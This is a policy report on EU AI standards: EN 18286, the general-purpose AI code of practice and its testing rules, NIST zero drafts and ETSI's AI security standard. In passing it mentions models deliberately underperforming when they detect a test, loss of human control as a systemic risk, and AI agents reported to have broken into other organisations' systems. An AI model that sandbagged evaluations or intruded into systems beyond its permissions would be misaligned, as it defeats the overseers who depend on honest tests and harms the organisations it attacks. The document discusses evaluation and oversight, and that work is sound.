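The iTeh listing also gave a publication date of 4 August but still marked the standard as unpublished, so this was probably the planned date. National bodies then adopted the text. The Estonian body, EVS, announced its version, EVS-EN 18286:2026, on 21 August in *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026).

CEN and CENELEC called EN 18286 a harmonised standard in July. They used the term correctly, since EU law applies it to any European standard adopted at the Commission's request to support harmonised EU legislation. But a company that followed the standard in August had no presumption of conformity, because the Commission had not yet cited it.

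Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cites the standard. The law firm Arthur Cox confirmed in its *Horizon Scanner* (2 December 2026) that providers who implement the standard benefit from a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The Commission's assessment was fairly quick, taking up about three months between adoption and citation, out of almost three and a half years from the first request.

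EN 18286 has a narrower legal effect than CEN and CENELEC suggested when they claimed that it "changes everything". Its presumption of conformity is for Article 17, so a provider of recruitment software can use the standard to show that the company manages its work properly. The provider still has to show separately that the software is accurate, that the training data are suitable and that a person can oversee the software's decisions.

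### Why Europe did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001

The EU could have saved time by using ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international management standard for AI. An agreement between CEN and ISO allows European bodies to adopt international standards in full, and the Commission prefers to use international standards where possible.

The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 of the AI Act and judged it unsuitable. It found "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and in the purpose of the two management systems. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives. The Act defines it as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and focuses on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

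If a recruitment tool unfairly rejects a small number of disabled applicants, a company following ISO/IEC 42001 could list this among its business risks, decide that complaints are unlikely and accept the risk. Under the Act, the risk is the harm to the applicants, so the company cannot dismiss it on the grounds that the effect on the business would be small. A conscientious company could also treat the harm this way under ISO/IEC 42001, but an auditor could not rely on the standard to require it.

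The two standards also differ in purpose. An organisation can use ISO/IEC 42001 to pursue goals it sets for itself, while EN 18286 is meant to help a provider comply with the Act. The enquiry draft still takes many of its definitions from ISO and IEC, and one annex shows how its clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can extend its existing system instead of building a second one.

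Critics of European regulation could fairly object that companies now need two overlapping standards, one for customers worldwide and another for the EU, which is the kind of duplication international standards are supposed to prevent. The Commission answers that a presumption of conformity should not rest on a standard written for another purpose. This is persuasive for Article 17, because the presumption makes it harder for a regulator to act even when the standard is too weak.

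### Risk management and the other drafts

The risk management standard, prEN 18228 ("pr" marks a draft), was still a working draft inside the committee when EN 18286 went to enquiry in October 2025. iTeh listed it as under development in the summer of 2026. On 30 July, CEN and CENELEC referred to the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as part of a set that would support the Act in future.

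The delay to prEN 18228, the risk management standard, affects other standards. Risk management is the first requirement the Act lists for high-risk systems, and a provider has to know which harms a system might cause before choosing tests or safeguards. The enquiry draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, refers readers to prEN 18228 for more about fundamental rights. A company can set up its quality management system now but may have to revise it when prEN 18228 is published.

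EN 18286, the standard on quality management, took about a year to get from the enquiry draft to citation. At that speed, any draft that enters public enquiry after December 2026 will not be cited before the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Companies also need time to read a new standard, change their procedures and perhaps retest their products. Standards on subjects like accuracy and robustness could take longer, because the committee has to agree on how to measure them for systems as different as recruitment software and water network controllers.

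### The October 2025 shortcut

CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their delayed standards before the EU changed the deadlines. Their technical boards, which oversee all their committees, met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* called an "exceptional package of measures". The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for information and final comments.

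The boards also shortened the approval process. If the result of a public enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish the standard. The committee would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

Several members of JTC 21 objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, the law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025). Critics thought that a smaller drafting circle and fewer stages would weaken the main principle of standard-setting, and some drafters argued that the shorter process was likely to seriously harm standardisation. According to CMS, the drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, subjects on which members had found it particularly hard to agree.

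Suppose a national delegation supports a draft at the enquiry but points out that its bias test overlooks older applicants, and the committee agrees. In the normal procedure, the committee would correct the test and members would vote on the corrected text. Under the shortcut, the faulty test would appear in the published standard. If the Commission then cited the standard, companies could rely on the test until the next version came out. The Commission's assessment might catch the fault, but the Commission says it cannot interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements.

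CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that they had consulted the organisations representing small companies, consumers, workers and the environment. The working groups would still see each draft, and the enquiry would be open to all national members and other interested parties. CMS added that CEN and CENELEC were relying on existing rules. A delegation with a serious objection could also vote against the draft at the enquiry, knowing it might not get another chance.

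This reply is more convincing on openness than on consensus, since people who comment on a draft normally expect an answer before it becomes a standard. The drafting group is easier to defend, because large committees are bad at writing clearly and the alternative in October 2025 seemed to be a law without any standards. But members who receive a nearly finished text for "final comments" have less influence than those who helped choose its structure.

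The Omnibus weakened the case for skipping votes, because it gave the committee another 16 months before the first duties begin. The EN 18286 listing suggests that CEN and CENELEC held a formal vote on that standard after all, although it does not include the number of votes. If so, the first standard passed a formal vote and still gained legal force well before the new deadline. The boards could reasonably hold formal votes on the more disputed drafts too.

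### Secret drafts and the Ombudsman

Outsiders find it hard to judge how much agreement there is in JTC 21, because most of its work is confidential. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) tells readers to contact their national standards body for details of unfinished standards. The CEN and CENELEC code of conduct tells participants not to reveal, without consent, who said what or whom another participant works for.

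Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public. The Commission already applies similar rules to its own expert groups. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025.

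Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice supported parts of the complaint. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards, because people should be able to read the law that applies to them. The standards bodies' copyright did not outweigh this interest.

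The Commission accepted that it had to disclose cited standards, but not drafts, minutes or agendas. It argued that the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts because they have no legal effect, and that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished texts. By this reasoning, EN 18286 became subject to the ruling when the Commission cited it in October 2026. A job applicant or a journalist should now be able to request it from the Commission, even though standards shops still sell it.

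People who can read the finished text still cannot tell from it who shaped it. The Commission told the complainant in August 2025 that it did not receive JTC 21's agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Yet its officials attend the meetings, and five of those responsible for the AI Act can open the committee's folders online. The platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, so someone who works for a large software company might appear only as a delegate of the Irish or German standards body.

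The Commission also disputed the claim that industry dominates. A questionnaire launched in March 2025 found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is useful evidence, but the full results are on the committee's restricted platform, and the "independent" experts may include consultants with undisclosed clients. A count of members also does not show who does most of the drafting. Large companies can more easily pay people to do that work.

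The EU has tried to reduce this imbalance through StandICT.eu, a programme that funds European experts' work on international standards. It has distributed more than €7 million to over 900 people, or roughly €8,000 each, which could cover travel and some working time but not years of committee work. Small companies have a stronger position than their budgets alone would give them, because their European association leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

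Anjinho was not fully satisfied by the Commission's reply. In a letter of 30 April, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosing minutes, agendas and lists of participants. She asked whether the Commission had legal means to demand more transparency from the standards bodies.

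On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act. But the Commission's 2025 request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report on participation, so a future request could plausibly oblige them to publish participants' affiliations.

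Publishing the minutes would be more difficult, because delegates may be less willing to compromise if their employers or governments can read every concession, and slower negotiations would make the delays worse. Publishing delegates' affiliations would affect the discussions less and would still show which interests were represented.

### The AI Office and the safety institutes

The AI Office has more influence on JTC 21 than its formal position suggests. Seven Commission officials, five of them from the office's regulation and compliance unit, are registered as observers. They attend plenary and working group meetings, explain the Act to the experts and warn them about problems. They do not vote or write the drafts.

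The same unit helps decide whether the Commission will cite the finished standard, so experts in JTC 21 have good reason to listen when one of these observers tells them that a draft is too vague. CEN and CENELEC could ignore the advice and publish the draft anyway, but companies would have much less reason to buy a standard that gave them no presumption of conformity. The office's AI safety unit, the part of the Commission that most resembles a safety institute, also helped review all the drafts in February 2025.

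AI safety institutes have no seat of their own on the European committee. Their staff would have to join through a national standards body, as in the ISO/IEC committee. The UK institute's staff could still do so because Britain is a member of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission has repeatedly encouraged national public authorities to take part. The committee does not publish its experts' affiliations, so outsiders cannot tell whether any institute employee has joined.

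The institutes' absence would matter less here than in work on frontier models. JTC 21 is writing standards for uses such as recruitment and border control, while most institutes concentrate on what the most capable models can do. Their experience would be most useful for the standards on robustness and cybersecurity. For example, the American institute found that testing an agent against a fixed list of attacks overestimates its security, and this applies just as much to an agent that handles job applications. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are closer to the institutes' usual work, and the EU has relied on a code of practice for those rules instead of waiting for a harmonised standard.

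## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, a year after the Act came into force. A standards committee would probably have needed at least three years to write European standards for these duties. The European Commission therefore appointed independent experts to write a code of practice, which they finished in about nine months. The code requires developers of the most capable models to test them rigorously and bring in outside evaluators, but it leaves many details of the tests open.

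### A substitute with a weaker legal effect

The EU's legislators expected standards to arrive late. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice, the first of which was due by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code had been ready by August 2025, the Commission could have written common rules itself. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the code as a way to make compliance easier while outside bodies develop the technical standards.

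The duties are in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model and deals mainly with documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity for models with "systemic risk", which means large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> basic calculations. Both articles let providers rely on a code to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

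A code gives companies less protection than a harmonised standard, because it does not shift the burden of proof to the regulator. If the AI Office suspects that a developer's tests for help with biological weapons were too easy, the developer can cite its adherence to the code as evidence, but the office can still decide that the tests did not meet the Act's requirements. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* notes that, according to the code's own objectives, following it does not guarantee compliance. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* overstates the code's effect by referring to a "presumption of compliance", since the European Commission calls the presumption of conformity "unique to harmonised standards".

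Signing still has practical advantages. The European Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, which makes its questions easier to predict. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties under the Act and must find another way to show that it meets them.

### Nine months of drafting

The AI Office organised the process, and 13 independent experts wrote the code as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including AI developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Nine of the experts wrote the chapter on safety and security and are named on the title page of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

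The experts produced three drafts before the final text. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, left out key performance indicators, the measurable targets that outsiders might have used to judge a company's work. It strengthened the reporting duties instead. That draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final version has ten. The experts could have merged some commitments, so the smaller number does not by itself show that they weakened the text.

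In February 2025, the code's drafters asked for more time to incorporate industry feedback (Kroet, 2025), and they later missed the 2 May deadline. The Commission published the code on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties began. This left companies very little time to adapt, although the AI Office could not enforce the duties until a year after they began.

Even with the delay, the experts took less than a quarter of the 41 months between the Commission's first request for high-risk standards and the first citation. They saved much of this time because they did not need consensus. If a developer and a civil society group disagreed about external testing, the chairs could hear both and decide.

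Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

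### What the safety chapter requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is free to read in full, applies only to models with systemic risk and assumes that about five to 15 companies will have to follow it. It warns that the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations could soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission updates it.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must hold back or restrict the model, improve its safeguards and repeat the assessment. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but must justify them to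 the AI Office and include a safety margin.

Testing is part of the analysis. The code calls for "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, and its Appendix 3 requires three qualities in them.

| Quality | Meaning | Examples of how to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The results are accurate in the test setting and free of serious flaws in method | Large enough samples; repeated tests under varied conditions; keeping test questions out of training data |
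| External validity | The results are a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test | Recording how the test differs from real conditions; using varied test environments |
| Reproducibility | Other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Repetition by independent testers; giving data and code securely to the AI Office; using technical standards for evaluation |

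These qualities can conflict. Keeping a test on biological weapons secret may protect its validity, but makes the test harder for others to reproduce. The code partly resolves this by letting a company give its material to the AI Office without publishing it. The last example in the table is more problematic, because there were hardly any technical standards for evaluating such models in July 2025.

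*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, had compiled practices that might promote the same three qualities. It drew on fields such as psychology, economics and biology, and covered benchmarks and "human uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. The suggestions are preliminary, and no standards body has approved them.

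### Testing a model's hacking ability under the code

Capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until a test shows what a model can really do, is one of the things the code leaves open. Under the code, a developer that wants to know whether its new model could help criminals take over a company's network would have to do roughly the following.

1. Describe a realistic scenario, including who the attackers are and what they want.
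2. Match the attackers' ability to get the most out of the model, for example by giving it the hacking software and carefully written prompts they would use.
3. Match the way customers will use the model, including any tools it will have in finished products.
4. Reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test.
5. Inspect the results for software faults or refusals that could make the model look less capable than it is.
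6. Report to the AI Office how it ran and scored the test, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

Teams that evaluate models need enough time, computing power and access to do it properly. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods, and teams should have access, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

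The code does not specify how many tokens a model may use in an evaluation or how many attempts it should get. When the UK institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on its simulated corporate network, the model's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt. One developer could stop at 10 million tokens and another at 100 million, and both could argue that they had used state-of-the-art methods, even though their results would not be comparable.

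The number of attempts matters as much. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A hundred failures out of a hundred attempts would lower this limit to about 3 per cent, but at 100 million tokens each, they could use ten billion tokens. The code mentions "large enough sample sizes" as one way to show internal validity and leaves the developer to decide what is large enough.

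Developers also differ in how they count successes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' published practices with this part of the code. It recorded the use of "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds in 20 per cent of single attempts would score about 67 per cent on pass@5. Either figure can be useful, since a patient attacker can try five times, but readers need to know which one the developer chose.

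In its rules on protecting models from theft, the code describes a hostile group outside government as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It gives no comparable description of the criminals whose skills a developer must match in a hacking test. An agreed testing standard could supply one. The standard could also require testers to keep raising the token budget until the model stops improving, which would stay useful longer than a fixed number.

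### Independent external evaluators

The code requires independent external evaluators, as well as the developer, to test a model before release, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. An evaluator may not depend on the developer for its finances, management or operations. A safety institute seems to meet this definition, so a test by the UK institute could probably count as an external evaluation.

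A developer can also go ahead without external evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to find qualified ones. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin, so this exception could matter a good deal.

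After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards. They may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules and, except in unusual cases, may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. The UK institute has no comparable legal protection.

The AI Office has started to define who counts as a qualified and independent external evaluator. In July 2026 it presented a scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Participants liked the proposal but raised concerns and asked for clearer criteria on financial independence. In its report of 21 October, the office said its views might change as the field developed.

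The office has planned a workshop for January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. Much about this arrangement is unsettled, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should grade these evaluators, how long they should stay and on what grounds a company might delay their reports. A standards committee would have to answer the same questions, but the office can try out an answer within months and revise it.

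### The AI Office as supervisor and member of the Network

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and restrict access to the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The UK and US institutes do similar technical work without any of these powers.

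Within weeks of gaining its new authority, the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

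The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. The office had found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disputed whether the AI Act covered the incidents. The case will test whether the office can obtain answers that a safety institute could only request.

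The office also represents the EU in the Network, so it takes part in discussions about good testing practice and can later judge companies by the result. Under the code, signatories must take account of relevant information about risks from initiatives such as the Network, if the AI Office has endorsed them for this purpose. A company could therefore have to consider a warning that no standards body has voted on.

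This combination makes the Network's work more useful in Europe, but it could make developers more guarded than they are with institutes that cannot fine them. The office must also protect the confidential information it receives, so it cannot simply pass a company's report to the British or Japanese institute. Signatories may remove material from their reports where national security law requires it, so an American company might have to withhold the results of classified US tests from the office.

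A staff shortage may limit the office more than any of these rules. The safety chapter's drafters wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and cited the UK institute's recruitment as an example. By August 2026 the office had the support of a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The office still needs its own engineers to run tests, though outside experts can help interpret them.

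### No standards request for general-purpose models

The European Commission has apparently not asked for any harmonised standards on general-purpose models. Its June 2025 request covers ten subjects, all for high-risk AI systems. On 10 November 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission was delaying work on standards for general-purpose models because it wanted to test the code first. In its published answers on AI standards, still online at the end of May 2026, the Commission described the standards under development as specifically for high-risk systems.

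CEN and CENELEC do not seem to have started work on general-purpose models on their own either. The deliverables they decided to speed up in October 2025 all came under the Commission's requests for standards on high-risk AI systems. They could draft a document on general-purpose models without a request, but it would bring no presumption of conformity.

Bertuzzi warned that companies could lack legal certainty until at least 2030, which is plausible. If the Commission issued a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would gain legal force in June 2030. ISO/IEC guidance on testing generative AI may be ready in about 2028, and under the code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same topics. Relying on these standards would help with methods but would not shift the burden of proof.

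The Commission has a reasonable case for waiting to request standards. The first reports under the code should show which instructions developers can follow and which they interpret in incompatible ways, and a committee that started without this experience might standardise poor tests. But the Commission could already request standards on the more settled parts, such as what a test report must contain. A common reporting format would also help regulators elsewhere, who, as Christoph points out, cannot easily reuse an evaluation written for the AI Office.

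### Influence, control and vague wording

Campaigners accused large technology companies of trying to weaken the code. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* described an intense lobbying campaign that several associations and non-governmental organisations had denounced. The extra time for industry feedback and the loss of the performance indicators are consistent with this account, though neither proves that lobbying changed the text. The final version still requires companies to pay for serious testing and give outsiders access, and Meta found it unacceptable.

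Companies may have more influence through the code's definitions. It defines "best practice" as what developers of these models accept as the best methods at the time, and "state of the art" as something beyond that. If all the leading developers ran weak tests, the standard for best practice would drop too. The "state of the art" definition offers some protection because the AI Office can point to better methods from universities or safety institutes.

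Signatories also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code. At the fourth meeting, in July 2026, the office said it would accept "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. These clauses let a developer judge its model by how much danger it adds to that of models already available.

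The objection about democratic control is harder to answer. Thirteen appointed experts wrote rules that affect companies and the public across Europe, and neither the European Parliament nor national standards delegations voted on the text. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirmed that the code was adequate, but only after the experts had finished it. Defenders can reply that elected legislators had already adopted the duties and that the code only explains how to meet them. That reply is less convincing where the code determines how much testing a dangerous model gets.

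The drafting of the code was easier to follow than that of harmonised standards, whose secrecy prompted questions from the European Ombudsman. Anyone could read the third draft, the drafters' names are public, and the final text is free. National delegations, however, have more power to change a standard than to change the code.

The code's vague wording causes the most trouble in practice. Signatories must use "appropriate" methods and give evaluators "adequate" access, but they can disagree in good faith about what those words require. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its practices align with the code. Outsiders can do little to check such a claim without measurable criteria, especially since companies only have to publish summaries of their reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

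Flexible wording also has advantages, since fixed scores or token limits could have gone out of date as quickly as the UK institute's hacking tests did. The code's drafters recommended a review roughly every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. An early example of that guidance, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), provides a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility for risk within a company, which the code covers in about a page. Developers have no comparable official checklist for the hacking test, where a difference in token budgets could determine whether a model appears safe to release.

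## Government drafts handed to standards bodies

A government that wants a standards body's approval quickly can write a complete first draft itself and give it to the committee. NIST and the UK government both tried this in 2025. The British text, on protecting AI systems from attack, became a European standard within a year. In September 2026, NIST had only just finished collecting comments on its first full draft, and no standards body had voted on it.

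### NIST's zero drafts

Companies and researchers had repeatedly told NIST that AI standards were needed quickly, and that they needed expertise from people who seldom sit on standards committees. It is hard to do both, so in March 2025 NIST started a pilot project to collect many of those people's views before the formal process begins. NIST turns the views into a "zero draft", a preliminary standard that is as thorough as possible, and sends it to a standards body with a proposal for a new project. Once NIST has chosen a topic, the work has four steps.

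1. NIST publishes a concept paper or outline and asks for comments.
2. NIST writes a full draft.
3. NIST revises the draft after further rounds of comment.
4. NIST submits the result to a standards body.

Anyone can comment by email, and any organisation can hold a "listening session" where its members give their views to NIST. A small charity can therefore take part without joining a national standards body or sending someone to meetings for years, though it gets no vote when the draft reaches the committee.

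*AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by Dunietz about the pilot, lists the four topics NIST originally offered. After asking for views, NIST chose two: testing, and public documentation of AI models and datasets. It set aside a shared vocabulary for the parts of AI systems and technical measures, such as watermarks, against the risks of AI-generated content.

Both drafts should end up at SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC. NIST cannot submit them directly, so they go first to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States on SC 42. INCITS/AI then decides whether to propose them as new projects.

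### A testing framework without test methods

NIST published its plan for the testing standard in the summer of 2025 and took comments until 12 September. NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes a general framework that any organisation could use to plan the evaluation of any AI system. Much of the document explains terms that people often confuse. Evaluation, the broadest term, covers any documented way of judging a system against set criteria. Testing is a method of evaluation that follows a strict procedure others can repeat.

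Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Suppose a bank orders a chatbot from a software company. The company verifies the chatbot by checking whether it meets the bank's written specification. The bank validates the chatbot by checking whether it does what the bank needs, which it may fail to do even if it meets the specification.

The framework would also help organisations to set objectives, choose methods that suit their resources and report the results. A report should explain what the evaluators could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are and why the evaluators made their main choices. NIST warns that many results will be probabilities and may hold only for a limited time. It also gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether an AI system is secure but examines only the model. The result would not measure the system's security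 because it would leave out the infrastructure around the model.

The outline leaves out specific test methods, except for an incomplete catalogue in an appendix. NIST's reason is that "the field is developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization at this point". This limit is sensible, but it means the standard would mainly help organisations with little experience of testing AI. It would not specify how two experienced laboratories could get comparable results from the same model.

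NIST also has to fit its framework around SC 42's series on AI testing, whose general overview came out two months after comments on NIST's outline closed. At the end of July 2026, NIST's project page still had only the outline of the testing standard. Meanwhile, NIST was working on other guidance for evaluators. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST AI 200-2, a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own evaluations. The method has much the same purpose as the planned zero draft, and NIST took comments on it until 6 October.

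### Templates for models and datasets

The documentation project is further along. Developers already publish information about their models and datasets, but they use many different templates, so a buyer may find that one developer reports something another leaves out. NIST's *Extended Outline* (September 2025) proposes shared templates. Documentation for a dataset would cover details such as its sources, intended use and limitations. Documentation for a model would describe the model and how its training and evaluation data affected it.

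According to the outline, many people were interested in documentation of whole AI systems, including the software around the model, but NIST left systems out because fewer people had studied or tried this kind of documentation. Others wanted the standard to specify exactly what developers should document. NIST made the templates a main part of the text but left most of the detailed instructions for completing them to a possible second document.

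NIST points out that evaluation results that help a customer choose a model could also help someone misuse it. Documentation can also reveal trade secrets, and it takes staff time that a small developer may not have. The outline therefore discusses these trade-offs before it presents the templates, and NIST asked reviewers which fields the standard should require and which it should only recommend.

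*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), dated 30 July, is the project's first full draft. ANSI announced it the next day in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) and suggested that the templates would be especially useful to organisations that cannot afford to develop their own. NIST asked for comments by 16 September and said the next revision might be the final one.

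NIST published this draft almost 17 months after the pilot launched, and comments closed more than 18 months after the launch. NIST then still had to revise the text, INCITS/AI had to agree to propose it, and SC 42's members had to accept the project. After that, SC 42 would begin its usual rounds of comments and ballots. Its projects have typically taken about three years. At that pace, a project accepted in early 2027 would produce a standard in about 2030.

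The zero draft is supposed to shorten those three years. Dunietz says NIST will submit it "at an advanced stage", which could save the committee much of the early drafting. Early comments might also reveal objections that would otherwise hold up a ballot. NIST probably spent some of the 17 months choosing topics and setting up a new process, work it would not have to repeat in full. But NIST cannot show that the pilot saves time overall until a standards body has worked on one of its drafts.

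### From a British code to a European standard

The UK government started with AI security, on which many governments already agreed. In November 2023 its National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for developing AI securely, written with the American agency CISA and endorsed by 19 international partners. The technology department then consulted on a proposed code of practice from 15 May to 9 August 2024. Eighty per cent of respondents supported the plan, and support for individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent.

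The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code is voluntary, and its 13 principles, divided into 72 provisions, cover an AI system from design to disposal. Under the code, an organisation should, for example, keep an inventory of its models and data, record what users and the system do, and delete data securely when it retires the system. The code also covers threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful material to a model's training data.

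Officials wrote the code so that a standards body could use it easily. They used "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, as standards bodies do, and commissioned a guide on how to follow the code. Both documents went to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which has more than 900 members, including companies, universities and governments.

ETSI's committee on securing AI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223. ETSI (2025) announced it on 23 April, less than 12 weeks after the government published the code. The specification has the same number of principles and provisions as the code.

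National standards bodies became involved when ETSI turned the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223. Hall, an official in the UK technology department, explains in the post *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that these bodies collect comments and vote. ETSI released a draft in September 2025 for a combined public enquiry and vote. The listing for the Slovenian edition, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), gives 30 November as the end of the enquiry and 8 December as the adoption date. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

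| Stage | NIST's documentation draft | UK cyber security code |
|---|---|---|
| Government asks for public input | March 2025 | May 2024 |
| Government publishes its full text | July 2026 (17 months) | January 2025 (8 months) |
| Standards body publishes a specification | Not reached by September 2026 | April 2025 (11 months) |
| Standards body adopts a full standard | Not reached by September 2026 | December 2025 (19 months) |

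The months in the table run from the first request for public input. The gap would look larger if the British count started with the finished code, which became a European standard in just over ten months.

EN 304 223 does not have the legal force of Europe's harmonised standards. The Estonian standards body's entry for the standard, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation that it supports, so following it brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The standard is free to download, unlike the ISO/IEC testing overview.

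### What ETSI changed

ETSI changed very little of the British text. The 39 provisions under the first six principles are almost word for word the same in the code, the specification and the European standard. ETSI added a few cross-references and replaced mentions of the code with mentions of its own document, but it missed one in the European standard, where the definition of "end-users" still refers to what developers are expected to do under "the voluntary Code".

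ETSI's *TS 104 223* (2025) connects the British code to EU law. For example, it explains that a developer under the specification can be a "provider" under the AI Act, which helps a company work out which duties it has. It also replaces the code's references to British data protection guidance with more general wording.

The specification lists 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it, including an Amazon white paper, an early version of OpenAI's safety framework and an Nvidia software tool. Some of these are policies that a company can change whenever it likes. The most significant change in the European standard, ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), is that it treats the same kind of material as optional background reading. This is an improvement because, under the specification, an auditor could have asked whether a hospital had followed Amazon's advice.

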